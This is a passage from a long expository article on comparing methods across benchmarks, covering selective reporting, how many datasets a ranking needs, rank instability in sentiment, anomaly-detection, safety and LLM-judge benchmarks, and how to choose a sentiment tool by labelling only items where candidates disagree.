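Such a search is misleading even if every option is reasonable, because it selects results that are favourable by chance. Suppose 13 methods are equally good, and each has a 1 in 13 chance of coming first in any one analysis. If a researcher runs ten independent analyses and reports the one in which a favoured method ranks highest, that method's chance of a reported first place rises from 8% to 1 − (12/13)¹⁰, or 55%. Real analyses reuse the same data, so the increase is smaller, but a reader who sees only the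 reported analysis cannot tell how many others the researcher tried. The researcher may not intend to mislead anyone, and may choose the favourable analysis because it seems more convincing.

Not all of the variation in this study is due to chance. A method that wins only on datasets with few patients may be better for small samples. That would be useful to report, but presenting it as an overall win would be a mistake. Because the 13 methods performed similarly, their ranks could change unusually easily, and rankings in other studies may be more stable.

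Researchers can protect themselves by publishing their choices before running the comparison. Nießl and colleagues also suggest hiding the methods' names until the analysis is complete and reporting how the ranking changes under other reasonable options.

### One ranking or separate results

A single ranking is simple, and someone who needs one method for many kinds of text has to combine the results somehow. If the benchmark's makers fix the datasets and the rule for combining them in advance, developers also have less freedom to report only the datasets on which their method does well. A single ranking loses little information when the datasets mostly agree. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines language models' results in this way, with more weight on benchmarks that carry more information about general capability. Zhang and colleagues found a large common factor in language models' scores,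 which supports this approach, at least for models of very different strengths.

The case for showing a profile, with separate results for each dataset, is stronger when users have different needs. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) studied this using votes on chatbots from LMArena. They argue that a list of the top k models should not leave out a model that a large group of users prefers to every model on the list. The size at which a group counts as large shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. The usual way of turning votes into one ranking can break this rule because it gives each model a single strength for all users.

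*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying too much on one leaderboard may lead companies to fit their models to it without otherwise improving them. Averaging scores across datasets also favours all-round methods. A method that is excellent on reviews and poor on everything else will rank low, even though it may be the best choice for someone who only has reviews.

For SentiBench, separate rankings for social networks, comments and reviews are more useful than one overall ranking, because the order on social networks poorly predicts the order on reviews. An overall ranking can still help to rule out tools that do badly everywhere. Publishing both has little downside, provided the makers specify in advance how they will compute the overall ranking.

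### What to publish so that readers can choose their own weights

With the score of every method on every dataset, readers can calculate an average that suits them. Suppose someone has a mixture of tweets and opinion articles and wants to choose between Umigon and VADER. Umigon leads by 3.15 points on the SemEval tweets and trails by 18.41 on the New York Times editorials. If w is the weight of the editorials, Umigon's average lead is

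3.15(1 − w) − 18.41w.

This is zero when w is about 0.15, so VADER has the higher average if editorials get more than about 15% of the weight. The reader only needs to know whether the editorials' weight is above or below that threshold.

These scores are macro-F1, however, and the weighted average of two macro-F1 scores is not the macro-F1 of the combined texts. To calculate the combined score, readers need a confusion table for each method and dataset. They can also use these tables to calculate another measure or adjust for a different class mix. If a method leaves texts unlabelled, its table should count them separately from texts it labels neutral.

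Publishing each method's output for every item is better still, because readers can then run paired tests and compute bootstrap intervals for any weighted average. If the makers cannot publish the outputs, they should at least give the number of items in each dataset and the standard error of the difference between each pair of methods. For methods trained from random starts, the makers should report each run separately.

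The table should mark failed runs as missing and state how the overall ranking handles them, so that readers can handle them differently. It should also briefly describe each dataset, including the source of the texts, the labelling convention and whether the dataset was used to develop any of the methods. Readers need this information to tell which datasets resemble their own texts and deserve more weight.

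## Judging how far a ranking extends to unseen datasets

Weighting the datasets in a results table helps only readers whose texts resemble those in some of the datasets. But a paper that calls method A better than method B usually implies that A will also tend to win on untested datasets. How well the comparison supports that claim depends on how many datasets it used, how much the results varied between them and how the datasets were chosen.

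### Why a large dataset still counts as one

Suppose method A leads method B by 3 points on a million tweets from one source. Sampling error is practically zero, so A is clearly better on tweets from that source. But the lead reflects both how the methods differ in general and how well each suits this dataset. All the tweets share the second effect, so adding more would measure the lead more precisely without showing how much of it would carry over to product reviews. That requires tests on other datasets, because the sample size for a claim about the methods in general is the number of datasets, which here is one.

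With several datasets, the calculation resembles the one for texts. Let d be A's mean lead over k datasets and s the standard deviation of the lead from one dataset to another. If the leads follow a normal distribution,

chance that a new dataset reverses the order = Φ(−d/s),

standard error of the mean lead = s/√k.

If the mean lead d is 2 points and s is 6, the chance of a reversal is Φ(−0.33), or 37%. The mean lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors when the number of datasets k is larger than (1.96 × 6/2)² = 34.6, so at least 35 datasets are needed. The table keeps s at 6 points and varies the mean lead.

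| Mean lead | Chance that a new dataset reverses the order | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 43% | 139 |
| 2 points | 37% | 35 |
| 4 points | 25% | 9 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of datasets needed. The values in the last column are slightly too low because the calculation assumes s is known. Estimating s from the same datasets increases the 35 to 38 and the 9 to 12.

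Testing on more datasets makes the mean lead more certain, but it does not make reversals less common. With results from a thousand datasets, an evaluator could be sure that A is 2 points better on average, and B would still win on 37% of new datasets. Someone who has only one dataset to label may care more about that 37% chance of a reversal than about the average lead.

Thirty-five datasets are also a bare minimum. If A's true mean lead is 2 points, a study of that size has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 71 datasets. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2015) describe how to plan the number of datasets this way in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*. They criticise claims that a method is better when these are made without a proper test, or with a test whose hypothesis is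 unclear.

Labelling more texts per dataset helps much less than adding datasets. In the earlier example with 500 texts, the standard error of a lead was 1.55 points. If every dataset has an error of that size, it accounts for only 2.4 of the 36 points of variance (s²) between datasets. Even unlimited texts would therefore lower s only from 6 to 5.8, and the number of datasets needed from 35 to 33.

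In SentiBench, VADER beats Umigon by an average of 1.9 points on the two sets of tweets and the New York Times editorials compared earlier. The three datasets contain about 15,000 texts, but VADER's leads on them are −3.2, −9.6 and 18.4 points. These leads have a standard deviation of 14.7 points, which gives their mean a standard error of 8.5, so the three datasets provide almost no evidence about which tool is better in general.

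### Collections that are not random samples

The calculation assumes that the leads are normally distributed and that the datasets are a random sample from the population of interest. Normality often matters little when there are many datasets, because averages tend towards a normal distribution. With few datasets, one extreme result can dominate both d and s, as the editorials do in the comparison of VADER and Umigon. The chance of a reversal depends on the shape of the distribution of leads, however many datasets there are.

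The second assumption is harder to meet because nobody has a list of all present and future sentiment datasets to draw from at random. Benchmark makers use what is available, and Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) note in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* that evaluators sometimes choose datasets for convenience. A collection may therefore contain too many datasets that are public, in English or already popular.

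Datasets in a collection may also resemble one another because the same people made them. In SentiBench, the teams that built SentiStrength and VADER made 10 of the 18 datasets. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the SentiStrength team used three non-expert annotators for each of its datasets, and the VADER team used 20 crowd workers. Datasets from one team probably share a labelling convention, so a method that suits one is more likely to suit the rest.

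A simple formula shows how costly such similarity can be. If A's leads on any two datasets in a collection have a correlation of r, then k datasets give only as much information about the mean lead as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 35 datasets are worth about eight, and no number of datasets is worth more than ten. An evaluator can avoid this limit only by adding datasets from other sources.

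### What the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out

Some researchers attribute changing winners to the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert. In one version, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on new items across all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

Suppose two methods label the same two new texts as positive or negative, and all four combinations of correct labels are equally likely. The first method labels them "positive, positive" and the second labels them "positive, negative".

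| Correct labels | First method, number right | Second method, number right |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 2 | 1 |
| Positive, negative | 1 | 2 |
| Negative, positive | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, negative | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each method wins in two of the four cases, and their averages are equal. Training examples would not help either method, because when all labellings are equally likely, the labels of old texts carry no information about the labels of new ones.

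Real texts are different. If "horrible" appeared mostly in negative reviews last year, it will probably do so again this year. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point in terms of compression. Data with a pattern can be described more briefly than by listing them in full, which is almost never possible for random data. Fewer than one in 500 random strings of zeros and ones have a description at least ten digits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are highly compressible, so they are very unlike the typical problem the theorem averages over. The paper also finds that convolutional networks, though designed for images, have a bias toward simple patterns that helps even on varied tables of data.

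The theorem does rule out a guarantee that a method will work on every conceivable problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), which builds on an analysis by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, distinguishes this absolute guarantee from one relative to a model, meaning the set of rules a method can learn. If the set is not too rich and there are enough examples, a method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the set. This relative guarantee is compatible with the theorem, but whether the set contains a good rule for classifying sentiment in tweets still depends on the data.

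Some tools tend to beat others on the kinds of text people have collected, as the Friedman test showed, so Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of the changing ranks in SentiBench to the theorem is misleading. If SentiBench's datasets were like the theorem's average problem, no method would be more accurate than another in the long run. Ribeiro and colleagues also use their results to recommend trying several methods on a sample of new data, and this advice is sound without the theorem.

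### Two hundred datasets or five

Anomaly detection, the search for unusual items such as fraudulent payments, has enough public datasets to study directly how many a ranking needs. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ranked seven algorithms on datasets drawn from a collection of 690. They varied the choice of datasets, the performance measure, the algorithms' settings and the random seeds, one factor at a time, with 100 random choices for each. Each ranking used 100 datasets, except when they were studying the effect of that number.

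Their measure of rank instability is the standard deviation of an algorithm's mean rank across these choices, averaged over the seven algorithms. The choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings contributed most, the performance measure contributed less, and the random seeds contributed very little. An instability of about 0.34 places is more than a fifth of the range of the seven algorithms' mean ranks, which ran from 3.37 to 4.88.

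Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the rankings. For any competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random configurations was enough to find one in which it won. This did not work for the two weak algorithms, one of which came first in only one of 1,016 rankings, while the other never did.

Klüttermann and colleagues estimate that reducing the instability to about 0.2 takes around 200 datasets, and they recommend at least that many. A rough calculation suggests why adding more eventually stops helping. A random rank between 1 and 7 has a standard deviation of 2, so the average of such ranks over k datasets has a standard deviation of 2/√k, which is 0.2 for 100 datasets and 0.14 for 200. The rest of the instability comes from choices such as the algorithms' settings, and more datasets do not reduce that part.

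An instability of 0.2 is still too high to separate close competitors. Two algorithms would need mean ranks about 0.6 places apart to differ clearly, but neighbours in this study are only 0.25 places apart on average. The figure of 200 datasets is also specific to seven fairly similar algorithms. Methods that differ more in strength would need fewer datasets, and methods with more settings to adjust might be less stable.

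Gusev and Zaytsev found a seemingly opposite result in time-series classification, which assigns labels to sequences of measurements such as heartbeat recordings. They looked for small groups of datasets on which classifiers rank in nearly the same order as on a full benchmark. The ranking of 35 classifiers on five well-chosen datasets had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on all 112.

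One of Gusev and Zaytsev's methods, farthest-first, describes each dataset by features that do not depend on the models' scores. It starts with the dataset furthest from the average and keeps adding the one least like any already chosen. They repeated the selection 200 times, each time from a random 80% of the datasets. The table shows their results, converted to average correlations with the full ranking, for groups of 2 to 20 datasets.

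| Field | Datasets | Models | Random choice | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text embedding | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In the first two fields, random groups produce rankings close to the full ranking, and careful selection improves them a little. For recommender systems, careful selection doesn't improve the correlation, though another selection method slightly reduces the average error in the models' ranks. Gusev and Zaytsev suggest that the available features don't capture why one recommender beats another. In a simulation, farthest-first selection worked much better than random choice when the features reflected the differences that determined the rankings, but hardly better when the features were mostly noise.

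The results on time series and anomaly detection are compatible because the studies had different targets. Gusev and Zaytsev tried to use five datasets to reproduce the ranking on the 112 from which they had drawn them. They did not address whether that ranking extends to a wider population of datasets, so any bias in the 112 remains in the five.

With 35 classifiers, a correlation of 0.95 still means that a classifier typically moves about three places, which is enough to change the winner. Five datasets can therefore save computing time on a first, rough ranking, but they are weak evidence that the top classifier will also beat the second on new data.

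### Stable ends and an unstable middle

Safety tests show that how far a ranking extends to unseen datasets can depend on which methods someone wants to compare. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that measure whether language models help with harmful requests. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, a language model instructed to identify unsafe responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected responses from 13 models and applied every scorer to the responses for every prompt set. They excluded one scorer from the rankings because it labeled almost everything unsafe, leaving 20 pairs of prompt set and scorer.

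The safest model, Gemma-2-IT, always ranked between 11th and 13th, where 13th is safest. Two models modified to stop refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, the ranks of a model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine positions, and those of two others, fine-tuned for medicine and finance, each spanned six. Including the two modified models makes agreement at the unsafe end easier, since almost any harm benchmark should detect them.

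Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A model's rank on one test is therefore a better guide to its rank on another for fraud than for privacy. However, the 20 combinations reuse the same responses, and all five benchmarks take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, so they don't count as 20 independent benchmarks.

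*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag a text as unsafe, on seven benchmarks with about 200 items each, half of them harmful. Dropping any one benchmark left the macro-F1 order of the five ranked models unchanged. The order by calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) was less stable. Its correlation with the order from all seven benchmarks fell to 0.70 when Hu dropped the Aegis benchmark.

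Rankings differ much more between individual benchmarks than the unchanged macro-F1 order suggests. This table gives each model's balanced accuracy in per cent, calculated from the error rates Hu reports.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 75.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| XSTest | 83.0 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 51.5 |
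| Ethics | 84.5 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| WildGuard | 81.5 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Aegis | 82.0 | 77.5 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| ToxiChat | 90.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
| ToxiGen | 82.5 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 63.5 | 52.5 |

The columns roughly follow the overall order, but only ToxiChat and ToxiGen match it exactly. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, Qwen and OLMo beat Gemma.

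Dropping one benchmark hides these changes because the other six still determine the average. Gemma leads Qwen by a total of 23.5 points over the seven benchmarks, and its largest lead is 14 points, on Ethics. Without Ethics, Gemma is still ahead by 1.6 points on average. The test shows that Gemma's first place does not depend on any single benchmark, but it does not estimate how Gemma would rank on an eighth.

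The formulas for d and s are better suited to that question. Gemma's mean lead over Qwen is 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 6.2, which puts it only 1.4 standard errors above zero. If the seven benchmarks were a random sample, Qwen would beat Gemma on about 29% of new ones. Some of the variation between benchmarks is sampling error, since each has only about 200 items. Gemma's lead over Llama is much more likely to hold on a new benchmark, because it is at least 15 points on all seven.

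Language models also serve as judges that compare other models' answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ranked 21 of these judges on three benchmarks by their kappa with the reference labels. According to the paper's text, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay in the top three on every benchmark. However, its table puts Claude Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place. That leaves only Gemini 3.1 Pro, although such a small gap is practically a tie.

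Other judges' ranks changed much more. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct answer. Kimi K2.5 ranks sixth on MT-Bench and fourth on JudgeBench. Their kappas are nearly equal on MT-Bench (0.465 for Llama and 0.461 for Kimi) but far apart on JudgeBench (0.283 and 0.720).

In the printed ranks, JudgeBench and RewardBench have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, while MT-Bench has a correlation of only about 0.5 with either. One reason may be that judging preference and judging correctness require different abilities. Another may be that all 21 judges have similar kappas on MT-Bench, between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences can change many ranks. In either case, a good rank on JudgeBench is useful evidence about a judge's rank on RewardBench but much weaker evidence about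 how well the judge matches human preferences.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Results on one dataset can support a claim about that dataset and about new items from the same source. The sample for such a claim is the set of items, so a paired confidence interval is the right tool. A developer whose future messages will come from the same platform, with the same labelling convention, may not need a broader claim.

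A claim about a type of data, such as tweets or harmful prompts, needs evidence from several datasets of that type, preferably from different makers. The report should give the mean lead, its standard deviation across datasets and the number of datasets on which each method won. Hu's results support the claim that Gemma is the best of the five moderators on average over these seven benchmarks. They are also good evidence that Gemma is better than Llama at content moderation generally, but they do not yet establish that it is better than Qwen.

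Claims about methods in general need the most evidence, and they also need to define the population of datasets they cover. "Better at sentiment analysis" could refer to all public datasets, all English text or whatever companies analyse, and a method's average lead may differ between these. Even hundreds of datasets support such a claim only as far as they represent that population. Showing that a method is generally weak is often easier, because a method that loses by a wide margin on varied datasets is unlikely to lead on the next.

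One real reversal disproves the claim that A always beats B, but A may still be better on average. If the claim is that a ranking holds for very different data, a dataset built to be different is a more demanding test than another similar one. ImageNot was such a test for image classifiers, and their order stayed the same, but this is evidence from only one dataset for claims about other kinds of images.

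## Choosing a method for a new dataset

The most direct way to choose a method for a new dataset is to test a few candidates on part of it. Comparing two methods' accuracy requires labels only for the items where their outputs differ, which can reduce the amount of labelling. Published rankings are still useful for choosing the candidates.

### From the decision to a shortlist

The first step is to state how the labels will be used and what harm each kind of error would do. A company that looks for angry messages so it can answer them is barely harmed by a false alarm, but it may lose a customer if it misses a message. False alarms do more harm on a forum that automatically bans users for hostile comments.

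The next step is to write the labelling rules, preferably before running any method, so that the outputs cannot influence them. The rules should settle the borderline cases that annotation guides often leave open, based on what the results will be used to decide. For example, a calm bug report should count as negative if the aim is to find unreliable software, but not if the aim is to reply to upset users. Two people can test the rules by labelling the same 50 texts separately. If they often disagree, the rules need more work.

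The shortlist should consist of methods that did well on datasets with similar text and labelling rules, in comparisons where they were prepared the way the user will prepare them. Three or four candidates are usually enough. Ideally they include different kinds of method and at least one that is simple and takes little compute to run.

### How many items to label

The test items should be a random sample of the texts that the method will have to label. Let d be the smallest lead in accuracy worth detecting and D the share of items on which exactly one method is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 5% significance level, the paired standard error gives a sample of about

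n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With a lead of 5 points and D at 20%, n is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620. The tester doesn't know D in advance, but it cannot exceed the share of items on which the outputs differ, which anyone can count without labels.

| Lead to detect (D = 20%) | Items in the sample | Items on which exactly one method is right |
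|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,740 | 347 |
| 5 points | 620 | 124 |
| 10 points | 150 | 30 |

### Labelling only the disagreements

With two classes, exactly one method is right whenever the outputs differ. When the outputs match, both methods are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect the difference in accuracy and don't need labels. That leaves about 124 of the 620 items in the sample to label. With three classes, both methods can also be wrong with different outputs. If that happens on another 5% of items, the number to label rises to 155.

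The same shortcut works for any score that adds up item by item, including the total cost of errors, but not for macro-F1.

The shortcut also leaves the methods' absolute accuracy unknown. Suppose A is right on 78 of the 124 disagreements and B on 46. A leads by 5.2 points, but its accuracy could be anything from 13% to 93%, depending on the 496 unlabeled items where the methods agree. Both might, for example, miss every sarcastic complaint. To estimate how common such shared errors are, the tester can label a random sample of the agreed items. If 90 out of 100 are correct, A's accuracy is about 85%, give or take five points. This takes 224 labels in all, instead of 620.

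### Guarding against a lucky winner

The highest score in a local test is partly luck. Suppose five methods are all 80% accurate and make their errors independently. On 200 items, the highest of their scores will average about 83%. Real methods share some errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

One safeguard is to hold back a second random sample. The tester uses the first sample to choose among methods, settings and prompts, then compares the winner with one rival on the second. This final comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

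If there are too few texts for two samples, the tester can keep the simpler method unless the confidence interval for the other method's lead excludes zero. This makes sense when the other method costs more to run or maintain. When both cost the same, it is reasonable to choose the one that is ahead even if the interval includes zero, because it is still the better guess, but the tester shouldn't report it as the better method.

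### Relying on a steady method

Someone who cannot run a test might prefer a method that seldom does badly, even if it is rarely the best. In SentiBench's three-class task, VADER never ranked first on any dataset, but it never ranked below seventh either. On the four datasets with full printed scores, its macro-F1 was between 1.2 and 9.6 points below the best method's, and 5.3 points below on average. Umigon ranked first on two of the four but was 19.6 points behind the best method on the New York Times editorials, and it averaged 6.8 points behind across the four.

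A perfect local test would therefore have gained about five points over always using VADER. That is worth a few hours of labelling for someone with many thousands of texts or important decisions to make, but perhaps not for a quick first look. VADER's results also cover only the kinds of text in SentiBench, and its smallest loss was on editorials that its makers collected. A steady method is probably most useful as a simple baseline in a local test. If the dataset has only a few hundred texts, labelling them all by hand may be easier than choosing a method.

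### An example from shortlist to decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A software company receives 20,000 forum messages a month and wants its staff to answer unhappy users. It decides that missing one such message is as bad as reading five messages unnecessarily. Its labelling rule counts a message as negative if the writer shows annoyance or disappointment, so a plain bug report does not count.

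The company uses published results on similar texts to shortlist a lexicon method for software texts, a supervised classifier and a language model. It labels a first sample of 150 messages and uses this sample to improve the language model's instructions. The classifier's training labels followed a different convention, so it flags many plain bug reports, and the company drops it.

The company then draws a new random sample of 620 messages. The two remaining methods disagree on 124 of them, and staff label these without knowing which method gave which output.

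| | Really negative | Not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Only the language model flags the message (84) | 44 | 40 |
| Only the lexicon method flags the message (40) | 12 | 28 |

The language model is right on 44 + 28 = 72 of these messages and the lexicon method is right on 52. The language model leads by 3.2 points of accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.7. Because the interval includes zero, these results don't establish which method is more accurate.

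Counting the errors in readings gives a clearer answer. On the messages where the methods disagree, the language model has 12 misses and 40 false alarms, which add up to 12 × 5 + 40 = 100 readings. The lexicon method has 44 misses and 28 false alarms, which add up to 248. To find the standard error of the 148-reading saving, the company takes the difference in readings on each message, sums the squares and applies the paired formula, which gives sqrt(1,468 − 148²/620), or about 38. The confidence interval runs from 74 to 222 readings. Running the language model on 620 messages costs as much as ten readings, so the company chooses it.

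A forum that bans users might weight the errors the other way round, counting a false alarm as five times as bad as a miss. With the same results, the weighted error total would then be 212 for the language model and 184 for the lexicon method. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so the forum would have no reason to pay for the language model.

The company also labels 100 of the 496 messages on which the methods agree. Among these 100, both methods correctly flagged 12 negative messages and missed six. If the same rates hold for all 496, the language model finds about 71% of the negative messages in the sample. It is the better choice, but the company should not assume that an unflagged user is happy.

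### How the choice of tool changed published findings

Researchers often use sentiment tools to compare groups of texts, and their conclusions can depend on the tool. In *On negative results when using sentiment analysis tools for software engineering research*, Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) used a different general-purpose tool to repeat two published studies of comments on the programming site GitHub. In *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2021) used four tools made for software texts to repeat one of these studies and a study of Stack Overflow questions.

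| Published finding | Original tool | Result with other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related GitHub comments are more negative than others | NLTK | Held with SentiStrength and all four software tools |
| Security discussions are more emotional | NLTK | No support with SentiStrength |
| Comments are more negative on Mondays | SentiStrength | No significant difference with NLTK |
| Comments in Java projects are more negative than in other languages | SentiStrength | With NLTK, comments in C projects were more negative |
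| Questions that express sentiment are less likely to get an accepted answer | SentiStrength | Held with Senti4SD, no support with the other three |

Factors other than the tool also contributed to these changes. Jongeling and colleagues had to recreate the GitHub data, and they first reran the original tool, SentiStrength, on it. It again found Mondays more negative than some other days, but mostly different days from those in the original study. The Monday finding had therefore partly changed before they switched tools. The Stack Overflow study had found that questions with few capital letters did better, but Novielli and colleagues could not confirm this with any tool. The change of sentiment tool is unlikely to explain this, because sentiment tools do not count capital letters.

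Two tools can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same texts. Jongeling and colleagues analyzed about 367,000 resolved issues from the GNOME software project. They found that positive issues took longer to resolve than negative ones when they used NLTK, but found the reverse when they used SentiStrength. Both results were highly significant, because a large dataset reduces random error but not a tool's systematic mistakes.

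The tools agreed poorly on individual texts. Jongeling and colleagues compared four general-purpose tools on 262 Jira comments and found kappas from −0.14 to 0.25 between pairs. Novielli and colleagues found kappas from 0.04 to 0.59 between pairs of software tools. They also labelled 600 texts by hand. On the GitHub comments, the best tool's kappa with the final labels was 0.50. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.54 with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from texts that are hard for anyone to label.

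A comparison between groups can survive many such errors. If a tool has recall r on negative texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a group with a true negative share s gets a measured share of

s × r + (1 − s) × f.

If r and f are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap times (r − f). With r at 0.6 and f at 0.2, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 4, which is in the right direction but too small. This may be why the security finding held with every tool while its size varied. Among commit comments, the gap in negative share ranged from 3 points with SentiStrength-SE to 10 with SentiStrength.

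The calculation fails if a tool makes different errors in the two groups. Security texts may contain more words such as "attack" that a tool wrongly counts as negative, and several tools could make this same mistake. A hand-labelled sample from each group would show whether r and f differ between the groups.

Researchers should therefore repeat their final analysis with a second method, preferably one that works differently. SentiStrength-SE and DEVA, for example, come from the same team and share a word list, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. If the conclusion changes, they should report both results.

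Another option is to analyse only the texts on which several tools agree. When Novielli and colleagues did this with three tools, kappa with the hand labels rose to 0.69 on GitHub and 0.60 on Stack Overflow. However, this kept only 66% of the GitHub comments and 36% of the Stack Overflow questions, and the texts kept are not a random selection. This can affect results, as Jongeling and colleagues saw with issue titles from the Apache Software Foundation. When either NLTK or SentiStrength classified the titles, issues with positive titles took longer to resolve than those with negative ones, but the difference disappeared among titles on which the tools agreed.

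### Choosing without labels

Someone without labels can look for a benchmark dataset with similar features and use the method that did best on it. The matching questionnaire for developer texts works this way. But methods may rank differently even on datasets that look similar.

In other tasks too, a method trained on labels from related data can do worse than one that needs no labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests ways to detect when models agree on a wrong answer. A detector trained on labels from related datasets scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that needed no labels scored 0.77.

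Another approach is to treat the majority output as the correct label and choose the method that matches it most often. This can favor less accurate methods when they share errors. Suppose A is 85% accurate on a two-class task, while B and C are each 75% accurate and always give the same output. B and C then form the majority on every text and appear to be 100% accurate. If A's errors are independent of theirs, A matches the majority only 67.5% of the time and ranks last.

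Language models share errors. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by guessing at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially correlated errors, especially among the more accurate models, so agreement may be most misleading when all the candidates are strong. Collecting more unlabelled scores does not solve this problem. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) explains that error rates cannot be determined from such scores without further assumptions, partly because differences in overall quality also make test results correlate.

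Agreement between candidates is more useful for choosing which items to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CODA, which combines all the candidates' outputs into provisional labels and uses these to estimate a confusion table for each candidate. It then calculates each candidate's probability of being the best from the tables and selects the item whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. A person labels that item, and CODA updates the tables and repeats the process.

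In more than half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best accuracy. This is consistent with the sample of 620, because finding a nearly best model among many is easier than establishing a 5-point lead between two. The study judged when CODA had succeeded by using the full set of labels, which a real user would not have. On two tasks with classes of unequal size, CODA did much worse than random sampling. On one of them, it chose a model that gave every text the same label.

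A language model can also supply the missing labels, but those labels may favour methods that make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a language model labels a two-class dataset with 90% accuracy. Method X is 85% accurate and its errors are independent of the language model's, so it matches the labels 78% of the time. Method Y is 80% accurate, but it makes the same mistake on 8 of every 10 texts that the language model gets wrong. It matches the labels 86% of the time, so it appears better than X.

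*Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) warns of this bias in a comparison of systems that write medical reports. It makes three checks worth copying: whether the labels stay the same when the language model repeats the work, whether one annotator's bias affects the ranking, and how well the labels match human experts' labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, although this also requires some human labels.

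Training a classifier on a language model's labels carries further risks. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports lower performance and unstable predictions, especially on complex tasks and rare classes. According to the paper, these problems should shrink as language models improve, so a current model may do better.

People without labels can often make some, since 124 labels at 30 seconds each take about an hour. Even a few can help. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a small labelled set with unlabelled items to estimate the performance of several classifiers, though its error limits are wider when the classifiers are weak.

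### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

Some users have no labels but know which models they prefer for their work. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, use such preferences to change how much each benchmark question counts. Their method, BenchAlign, gives each model a weighted sum of its results on the individual questions. For every pair in which users prefer model i to model j, it calculates the penalty

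log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is a model's weighted score. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model is 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the two are level and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. BenchAlign adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible, then uses them to rank new models.

The experiments used about 4,400 language models and 21,000 questions. In one test, weights learned from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were used to rank larger models by helpfulness. They put 76.5% of pairs in the preferred order, compared with 60.5% for equal weights and 67.8% for the single task that best matched the preferences. With a different measure of helpfulness, the learned weights reached only 63.7%, barely more than the best single task at 60.6%. Reweighting cannot help much if the benchmark has few questions related to what users want.

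The preferences in this study were also simulated by reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, so the results may not carry over to real users. When models were not specially selected, BenchAlign needed about 1,000 of them and 5,000 questions. In some tests, 20 or fewer well-chosen models were enough, but the team found them by checking many groups against the final results and could not identify them in advance. Reweighting may therefore suit an organisation that runs a large leaderboard and collects many preferences. Someone with one dataset and a few candidates will usually learn more by labelling the items on which the candidates disagree.
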